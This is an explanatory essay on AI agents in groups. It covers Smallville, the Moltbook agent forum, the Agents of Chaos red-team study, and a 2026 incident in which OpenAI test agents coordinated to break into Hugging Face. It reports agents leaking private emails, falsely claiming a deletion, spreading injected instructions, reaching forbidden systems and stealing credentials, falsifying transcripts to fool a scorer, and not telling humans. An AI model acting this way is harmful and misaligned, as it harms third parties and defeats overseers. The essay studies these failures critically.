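This was a single run, and another might have brought two guests or ten. Repeating it would have meant spending thousands of dollars and several real days to simulate two days in Smallville. But nobody had scripted the invitations, and the news had to pass from agent to agent through a chain of conversations, where any of them could have forgotten it.

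To test how believable the agents were, Park and colleagues interviewed them with questions such as "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" They also had paid workers watch a replay of an agent's life and answer in its place. A hundred people then ranked the answers. The full agents scored 29.9, agents without reflection 26.9, agents without reflection or planning 25.6, the paid workers 23.0, and agents with no access to their memories 21.2. If the researchers kept the usual settings of their rating system, a full agent would rank above one with no access to its memories about nine times in ten.

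The agents' lead over people is less impressive than it sounds, because the workers were not actors or writers and the team meant only to check for basic competence. A believable answer may also be a poor guide to what a real shopkeeper or student would do.

Some of the agents made odd mistakes. Tom was certain that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but didn't know whether the party was happening. Yuriko confused her neighbour, Adam Smith, with the economist and said he had written *Wealth of Nations*. Several agents walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because they assumed that, like most dormitory bathrooms, it had room for more.

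They were also too agreeable, like the debating agents of the same year. Isabella rarely turned down an idea for her party, even a professional networking event. She gradually took on other agents' interests and ended up describing herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues warned that someone might use a carefully worded conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened, though no one in Smallville had a reason to try.

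### OpenClaw and a forum for agents

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began building OpenClaw in November 2025. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and message through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. *Agents of Chaos* explains that when OpenClaw runs on a personal computer, it can by default reach every file, password and service on it. OpenClaw keeps its memory, its instructions and a description of its character in text files, all of which it can rewrite. By default, a timer called the heartbeat wakes it every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention.

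Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook for such agents on January 28, 2026. It looks like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for different topics. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, a person shares a sign-up link with their agent, and the agent joins by itself. The agent gets a key, which works like a password for programs, and comes back every four hours or more to read and perhaps write something. People may read the site but are not supposed to post.

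Schlicht says he had an AI assistant write all of the site's code. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian summary of an NBC report, he also put his own bot, Clawd Clawderberg, in charge of greeting new users, deleting spam and banning troublemakers.

The agents exchanged technical advice, complained about their owners and debated whether they were conscious. In one widely shared post, an agent said it had carefully summarised a 47-page document and its owner had then asked for something shorter. Others wrote manifestos about the end of humanity, discussed a private language and founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, in which the heartbeat is a prayer. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

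### Two million agents, or far fewer

By the time Meta bought the site in March, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, but registrations are a poor measure of how many agents took part. The security researcher Gal Nagli wrote that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian report. The site showed about 1.4 million at the time, so more than a third may have been his.

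The security firm Wiz found that around 17,000 human accounts stood behind 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account. Studies that count only agents with some activity give smaller numbers than the site does. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counts 55,932 over two weeks, of which only 9,838 posted five times or more. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and colleagues (2026) use a larger dataset and count about 185,000, still far more than Smallville's 25.

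Wiz could see the ratio because the database was unprotected. It exposed the agents' keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone who found a key could post as that agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February and replaced all the keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Fixing the database did not make the posts safe to read. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content, as Li reports. If an agent reads 50 posts on a visit and the injections are evenly spread, the chance that it meets at least one is

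$$1 - 0.974^{50} \approx 73\%.$$

Most of these attempts may have failed, since a model can read an injected instruction without following it. But an agent that visits several times a day will read many of them. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the agents there as personal assistants and coding agents that posted on the side, so some may also have had access to their owners' email.

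### How much did people write?

Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person gives orders at any hour. He therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts,

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}.$$

If an agent waits 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts, its CoV is about 0.2. If it waits 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the mean is still four hours but the CoV is about 1.4.

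Of the agents with five or more posts, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% were above 1, which he treats as a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between.

The first figure is probably too low. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on a quarter of its visits has a CoV of $\sqrt{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.87$, even if its owner never gives it an order. The second figure could be too high because of the shutdown. An agent that posts every four hours for two weeks, apart from one gap of 48 hours, has a CoV of 1.1 if the gap is included.

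The gap also complicates the test that Li relies on most. He expected agents with attentive owners to return first after the shutdown, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular posters, compared with 36.9% overall. But agents that returned so quickly had probably posted before the shutdown too, and the gap alone could make them look irregular. A second check found no clear connection between irregular timing and promotional wording or other possible signs of human prompting.

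So nobody knows what share of Moltbook people wrote or ordered, but there is better evidence about the famous posts. Li traced six viral themes back to the first agents that raised them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One came from the site's own suggestions to agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. CNBC reported that people seemed to direct the posts one by one. These investigations reached similar conclusions by different methods, so the posts about consciousness and rebellion are very weak evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

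Automation was a problem too. Four accounts that posted within fractions of a second of each other wrote about a third of all comments in Li's data. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

### Together or side by side

In Smallville, Isabella's conversations changed what she later said about herself. It is less clear whether the agents on Moltbook affected each other at all. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether their posting is social or an "as-if performance".

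Most exchanges were very short. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented on the first agent's posts in return, and such mutual contact was 23 times rarer than in human networks. Another team found that about a third of all messages were copies of popular templates.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds little sign that agents adapt to those they interact with. The agents' posts did not become more alike through direct contact, and no agent kept a lasting influence over the others. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more evidence of adaptation. These agents responded strongly to upvotes, took on the norms of their communities and enforced those norms on others.

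Both results may be right. An agent can ignore replies from other agents and still write more of whatever the site rewards, because it only needs to see which posts are at the top of the page. Shared norms are also weak evidence of influence, because agents that run on the same model and read the same community description may write similar posts without reading each other's.

De Marzo and colleagues found that on Moltbook, as on human forums, a few agents and posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades over time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes did not grow in proportion to the size of a discussion. Attention was also more concentrated than among people, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A page that puts popular posts first will make them more popular whoever is reading, so such patterns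 don't show that agents think or feel like people on Reddit.

It is hard to tell from data collected afterwards whether agents influenced one another or behaved as they did because of a shared model, a shared template or an owner's instructions. As a clearer test, Moltbook could have given random posts a few extra upvotes and checked whether the agents that wrote or read them changed what they wrote next.

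### After the first weeks

Meta confirmed on March 10 that it had bought Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division. Andrej Karpathy first called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, but soon called it "a dumpster fire".

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and in July OpenClaw announced plans for an independent nonprofit foundation. By August, the project had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, and GitHub described it as the fastest-growing project in its history, according to Mint's *OpenClaw creator turns to X after app review delay*. Stars measure interest, so far fewer people may have given the agent access to their email. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) notes that the foundation's chief architect gave an interview in November about the project's first year and its efforts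 to win over companies.

### Two weeks with six agents

The experiment in which Ash and Flux talked for nine days also tested what happens when strangers can write to an OpenClaw agent. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to get six agents to misbehave. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

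Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a long-term memory and access to Discord. It could run almost any command on its machine and change its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, and the other researchers were "non-owners", who could write to the agent but had no authority over it.

The agents were less independent than this setup suggests. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed, and the agents rarely used the heartbeat to pursue a goal unless someone had told them to. This fits the suspicion that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook.

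Many of the failures began with a request from someone the agent had no reason to obey. Doug and Mira listed, moved and created files for non-owners, even when the request didn't benefit their owner. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which concerned that person. In another test, an agent refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email, which contained that number, a bank account number and medical details.

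Ash also reported work it had not done. A non-owner had told it a secret by email and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for this, so with the non-owner's approval it wiped its own mail setup and announced that the secret was gone. The email was still in the online mailbox, and Ash could not use its own mail until its owner set it up again. Ash then described the episode on Moltbook, where another agent put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

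Appeals to guilt also worked on Ash. It had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected each offer and demanded more, until Ash agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had stopped responding and then answered the next person who wrote. When its owner told Ash that the server was its own, it decided to stay.

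### Where the agents held firm

In five further cases, the researchers expected a failure that did not occur. One agent rejected more than 14 attempts to make it accept false claims of authority and would not pass on a fake system announcement to other agents. Another refused to send an email under a forged name, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already shown a non-owner private emails, refused to alter them.

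The agents Doug and Mira both rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but partly by luck. To check the claim, they asked whoever was using the supposedly stolen account, who replied that the account was genuine. An impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

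*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for breaches and didn't record every failed attempt. Several of them failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The most damaging cases mainly involved agents running on Kimi K2.5. This may reflect the model, but Ash also received far more attention than the other agents, and nobody ran the same test on both models.

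### How an instruction spreads

Smallville's agents spread a party invitation by telling whoever they met. An attacker's instruction can spread the same way. In one case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules for the Discord server that the non-owner could still edit. Under later versions of the rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the rules with another agent without being asked, which gave the non-owner a possible way to influence an agent they had never contacted.

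In a case added after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and made up a serious accusation against a fictional man. Ash sent a warning about him to all its contacts, and some of them asked about it within minutes.

A rough model shows when a message of this kind would keep spreading. Suppose 100 agents read each copy and a share $p$ of them obey it and pass it on. Each copy then produces $100p$ new ones. If $p$ is 0.5%, each copy produces half a copy on average, and the message dies out after about two copies, including the first. If $p$ is 2%, each copy produces two more, and the tenth round alone has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ copies.

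An agent that resists 98% of attempts would therefore be quite safe in a private chat but could still help keep a message spreading on a busy forum. In practice, the spread would slow as agents saw the same message again, and a moderator could delete it. But a post at the top of Moltbook might have had far more than 100 readers.

There is little firm evidence that anything spread this far. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites studies that report coordinated groups of agents and stolen keys on Moltbook, but a few people controlled so many accounts that one person may have run all the agents in a coordinated group. The fake announcement in *Agents of Chaos* did not spread past the first agent.

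Useful warnings spread between agents in the same way. A researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later discussed the request, Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira, who agreed to be more careful. Cutting off all contact between agents would also have prevented this warning.

*Agents of Chaos* treats prompt injection as part of how language models work, because instructions and ordinary text reach the model in the same form. If that is right, some protection has to come from outside the agent. For example, the program could check the sender's permanent account number instead of the displayed name, or let the agent read mail but not forward it.

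In *Chancen der KI*, an interview with the Austrian magazine trend, Steinberger says that each of his work agents at OpenAI has a "guardian" to which it must justify actions such as sending a file. TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* quotes him saying that agents often back down or find a simpler way when challenged. This sounds sensible, but he offers no figures. Project Vend's manager could also refuse requests, but it approved most of them and believed the forged board minutes. A guardian is likely to help more if it has the owner's actual rules and can't be persuaded by the same message that misled the agent.

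### Who answers for the damage?

Ash wiped its mail setup after a non-owner asked for the deletion and approved the method. Ash's owner had not limited who could give such orders, OpenClaw's developers had built software that allowed them, and Moonshot AI had trained a model that complied under pressure. *Agents of Chaos* lists these parties but leaves open which is responsible.

In this case, the logs at least recorded who had done what. Actions are harder to trace when one agent's message causes another agent to act, particularly if the two have different owners. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative that prioritises agent identity and authorisation, which would help establish who sent an order and whether they were allowed to. On Moltbook, linking an agent to a person was optional, so someone harmed by an agent there might have had nobody to complain to.

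## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems behind its model-sharing site. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on security tasks, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

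OpenAI's agents began as autonomous agents, because nobody had given them a channel for communicating in this test, and became communicative ones during the run. By contrast, programmers had paired up ChatDev's agents to talk, and Moltbook's founder opened the site as a place for agents to meet. OpenAI's agents also all belonged to one company, unlike those on Moltbook.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the main model, an internal research prototype, was trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. In some training tasks, agents had an official tool for delegating work and exchanging information. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating carried over to tasks without the tool, where agents sometimes improvised a channel and training then rewarded the result. OpenAI had intended the agents to learn to collaborate, but had not planned this channel or what they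 used it for.

### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must turn that weakness into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

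None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

Many of these tasks probably had no proper solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. The share nobody had solved was lower, at 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

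### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents had been leaving each other notes for two months before the attack. This sequence comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared internal service, asking others for it | |
| Late May | Agents exchanged more notes and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed both |
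| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the test and its message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' heavy traffic took the service down | OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up new boards | |
| July 10 | An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the board | |
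| July 11 | Agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined in | |
| July 12–13 | Agents reached more systems and copied private data and code | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and it then recognised and disclosed its role |

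While investigating the alert of July 19, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. This was how OpenAI learned that the two companies had been investigating the same break-in.

### Handing on work and giving up a run

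The closest look at the agents' conversations is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reconstructs the conversations from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

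The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. After seven hours it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared on the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The successor handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with the successor.

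The agents also developed some common office habits on their own. They named an owner for each project, used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, and set up mailboxes when the list of messages grew too long. By the evening of July 9, that list had reached 14 megabytes, or roughly three million tokens, far more than a model could sensibly read. MetaGPT had solved a similar problem by letting agents subscribe to the documents they needed. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

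More surprisingly, some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. Certain experiments could reveal how the scorer worked but might ruin the run of the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left to run them, and sometimes put considerable pressure on those agents. One agent with plenty of budget hesitated, then agreed, reasoning "Sacrifice rational". Another, called 53927, volunteered for a risky test and never reported back. Within minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

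The coordination often failed, too. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None answered in time, so the agent went ahead. Other agents overwrote shared files or ignored requests to pause.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. They are less sure how much of the coordination helped. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer and still hadn't found one by July 13.

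### Breaking in to learn how the test was scored

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and label the reasons each gave. An agent could have more than one label.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
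| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they acknowledge that the two motives are hard to separate.

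The agents' interest in the scorer came from a mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out what the flags were. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents could have submitted the flags on July 9 and received full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores.

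OpenAI puts more weight on the models' search for solutions. Its first statement, on July 21, described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" (OpenAI, 2026), and its August report still says they looked for answers online. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the agents' reasoning better, because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

In either case, there is little sign that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously. This offers some reassurance about motive but very little about safety, because Hugging Face still lost control of private data and credentials.

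### One refusal and a veto

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some asked themselves whether it was ethical, and most of those carried on. One reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that saw what another agent had uploaded to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and refused to take part. A second agent had credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either, but kept using other access it had no right to.

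Discussion on the board also stopped one plan. An agent wanted to email a researcher from a hijacked account to request access to a private dataset, and asked the others to approve or veto it. One objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet the agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

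No agent is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. OpenAI could give agents an obvious way to report problems in such tests, which would show whether the lack of one was what stopped them.

Many agents also aimed to hide how they had obtained their flags. At least a fifth showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, apparently as tests. The intended target was nearly always the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, mostly aimed at Hugging Face.

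### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the period they reviewed and could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important beyond what they mark in the text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the review covered only July 7–13. It excluded the notes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the training that produced the behaviour and the quality of OpenAI's response.

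A bigger problem is that the team had to rely on agents to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive action was deceptive. The team found no case of deliberate lying but isn't confident it would have caught one.

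The counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable because they come from logs. The findings on motive and deception are more tentative, and there may have been other refusals besides the one known.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* goes further, asking for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The commenter also suggests a law requiring companies to submit to such investigations after serious incidents.

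### Reward, peer pressure or poor containment?

One explanation is that each agent started looking for a way round its test simply because it was trying to pass. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded both. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets were also the most likely to end up on the board.

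Self-interest explains the sacrifices less well. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and could run an experiment that would end its own run but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain three expected passes and lose 0.02, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse. Some volunteers had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their chances. Others, however, shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task. Training that rewards collaboration could have produced this habit even if no agent calculated what it stood to gain.

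A second explanation is group influence. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. In one case, an agent paused because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and another wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. This resembles the debates in which agents gave up right answers under peer pressure. But the high rate of joining doesn't prove conformity, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar problems, so many might have made the same choice alone.

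The agents sometimes coordinated poorly, but most of the damage came when they coordinated well, so calling the incident a coordination failure is a bit misleading.

The clearest criticism is of OpenAI's containment. A team saw the notes and the internet access in May. In June, staff linked an alert to the improvised board and let the test run. In July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests within days, while the leaders handling the incident didn't understand what the board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signs. People could have prevented the attack at several points without understanding the agents' motives.

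Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have removed the behaviour. The first agent to try to get out did so on May 8, during an ordinary spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. It had no board to draw encouragement from and no instruction to attack anything.

### Other agents on the open internet

Agents outside this group have also crossed boundaries. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. So agents can reach systems they should leave alone without a board of 1,200 members, though such a board probably makes a large and persistent attack easier.

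AISI's figure amounts to 8.2% of runs. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty from chance alone would span roughly 5–14%. This rate does not measure the risk that an office assistant would do something similar. An agent in a security test is already supposed to look for weaknesses, so attacking the wrong system departs much less from its task than it would for an agent booking a restaurant. The Anthropic figure is a count of victims, and calculating a rate would require the number of tests in which such a breach was possible.

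The OpenAI figures are no better for this purpose. If the company launched 20,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. But one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so the 700 did not each decide separately to look for a way into Hugging Face. The same test without a board might have produced a handful of attackers or none.

To estimate the effect of normal operating conditions, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which models had the instructions and surrounding program of its public products. These models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Applying this reduction crudely to the 700 attackers would leave seven. This is a large improvement, but seven agents could still do damage if one found a way in and told the others.

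### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, by July 25, all use and further training of the main model. It moved the model to restricted storage and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It also reduced internet access from its research systems and began requiring stronger isolation for risky tests, with several independent barriers so that a single failure isn't enough to let a model out.

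OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, where it had been less common than in the company's own coding work. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A new protocol is meant to settle who decides, which was unclear in June and July.

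According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI tuned the monitoring after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so detecting the same behaviour again is an easy test. The method also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. The agents were very careful about the actions in their transcripts but seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. A model that expected monitoring might be more careful about what it wrote.

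OpenAI plans to train models to be warier of messages from unverified sources when communicating with other agents. It still wants them to collaborate on shared tasks, so they will have to distinguish legitimate collaborators from unknown agents on an improvised message board. That may be difficult when an unknown agent is a copy of the same model, has the same problem and offers help.

The old messages can also cause harm after the agents that wrote them have stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier attackers had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down a group of agents may therefore not be enough unless someone also deletes what they wrote.
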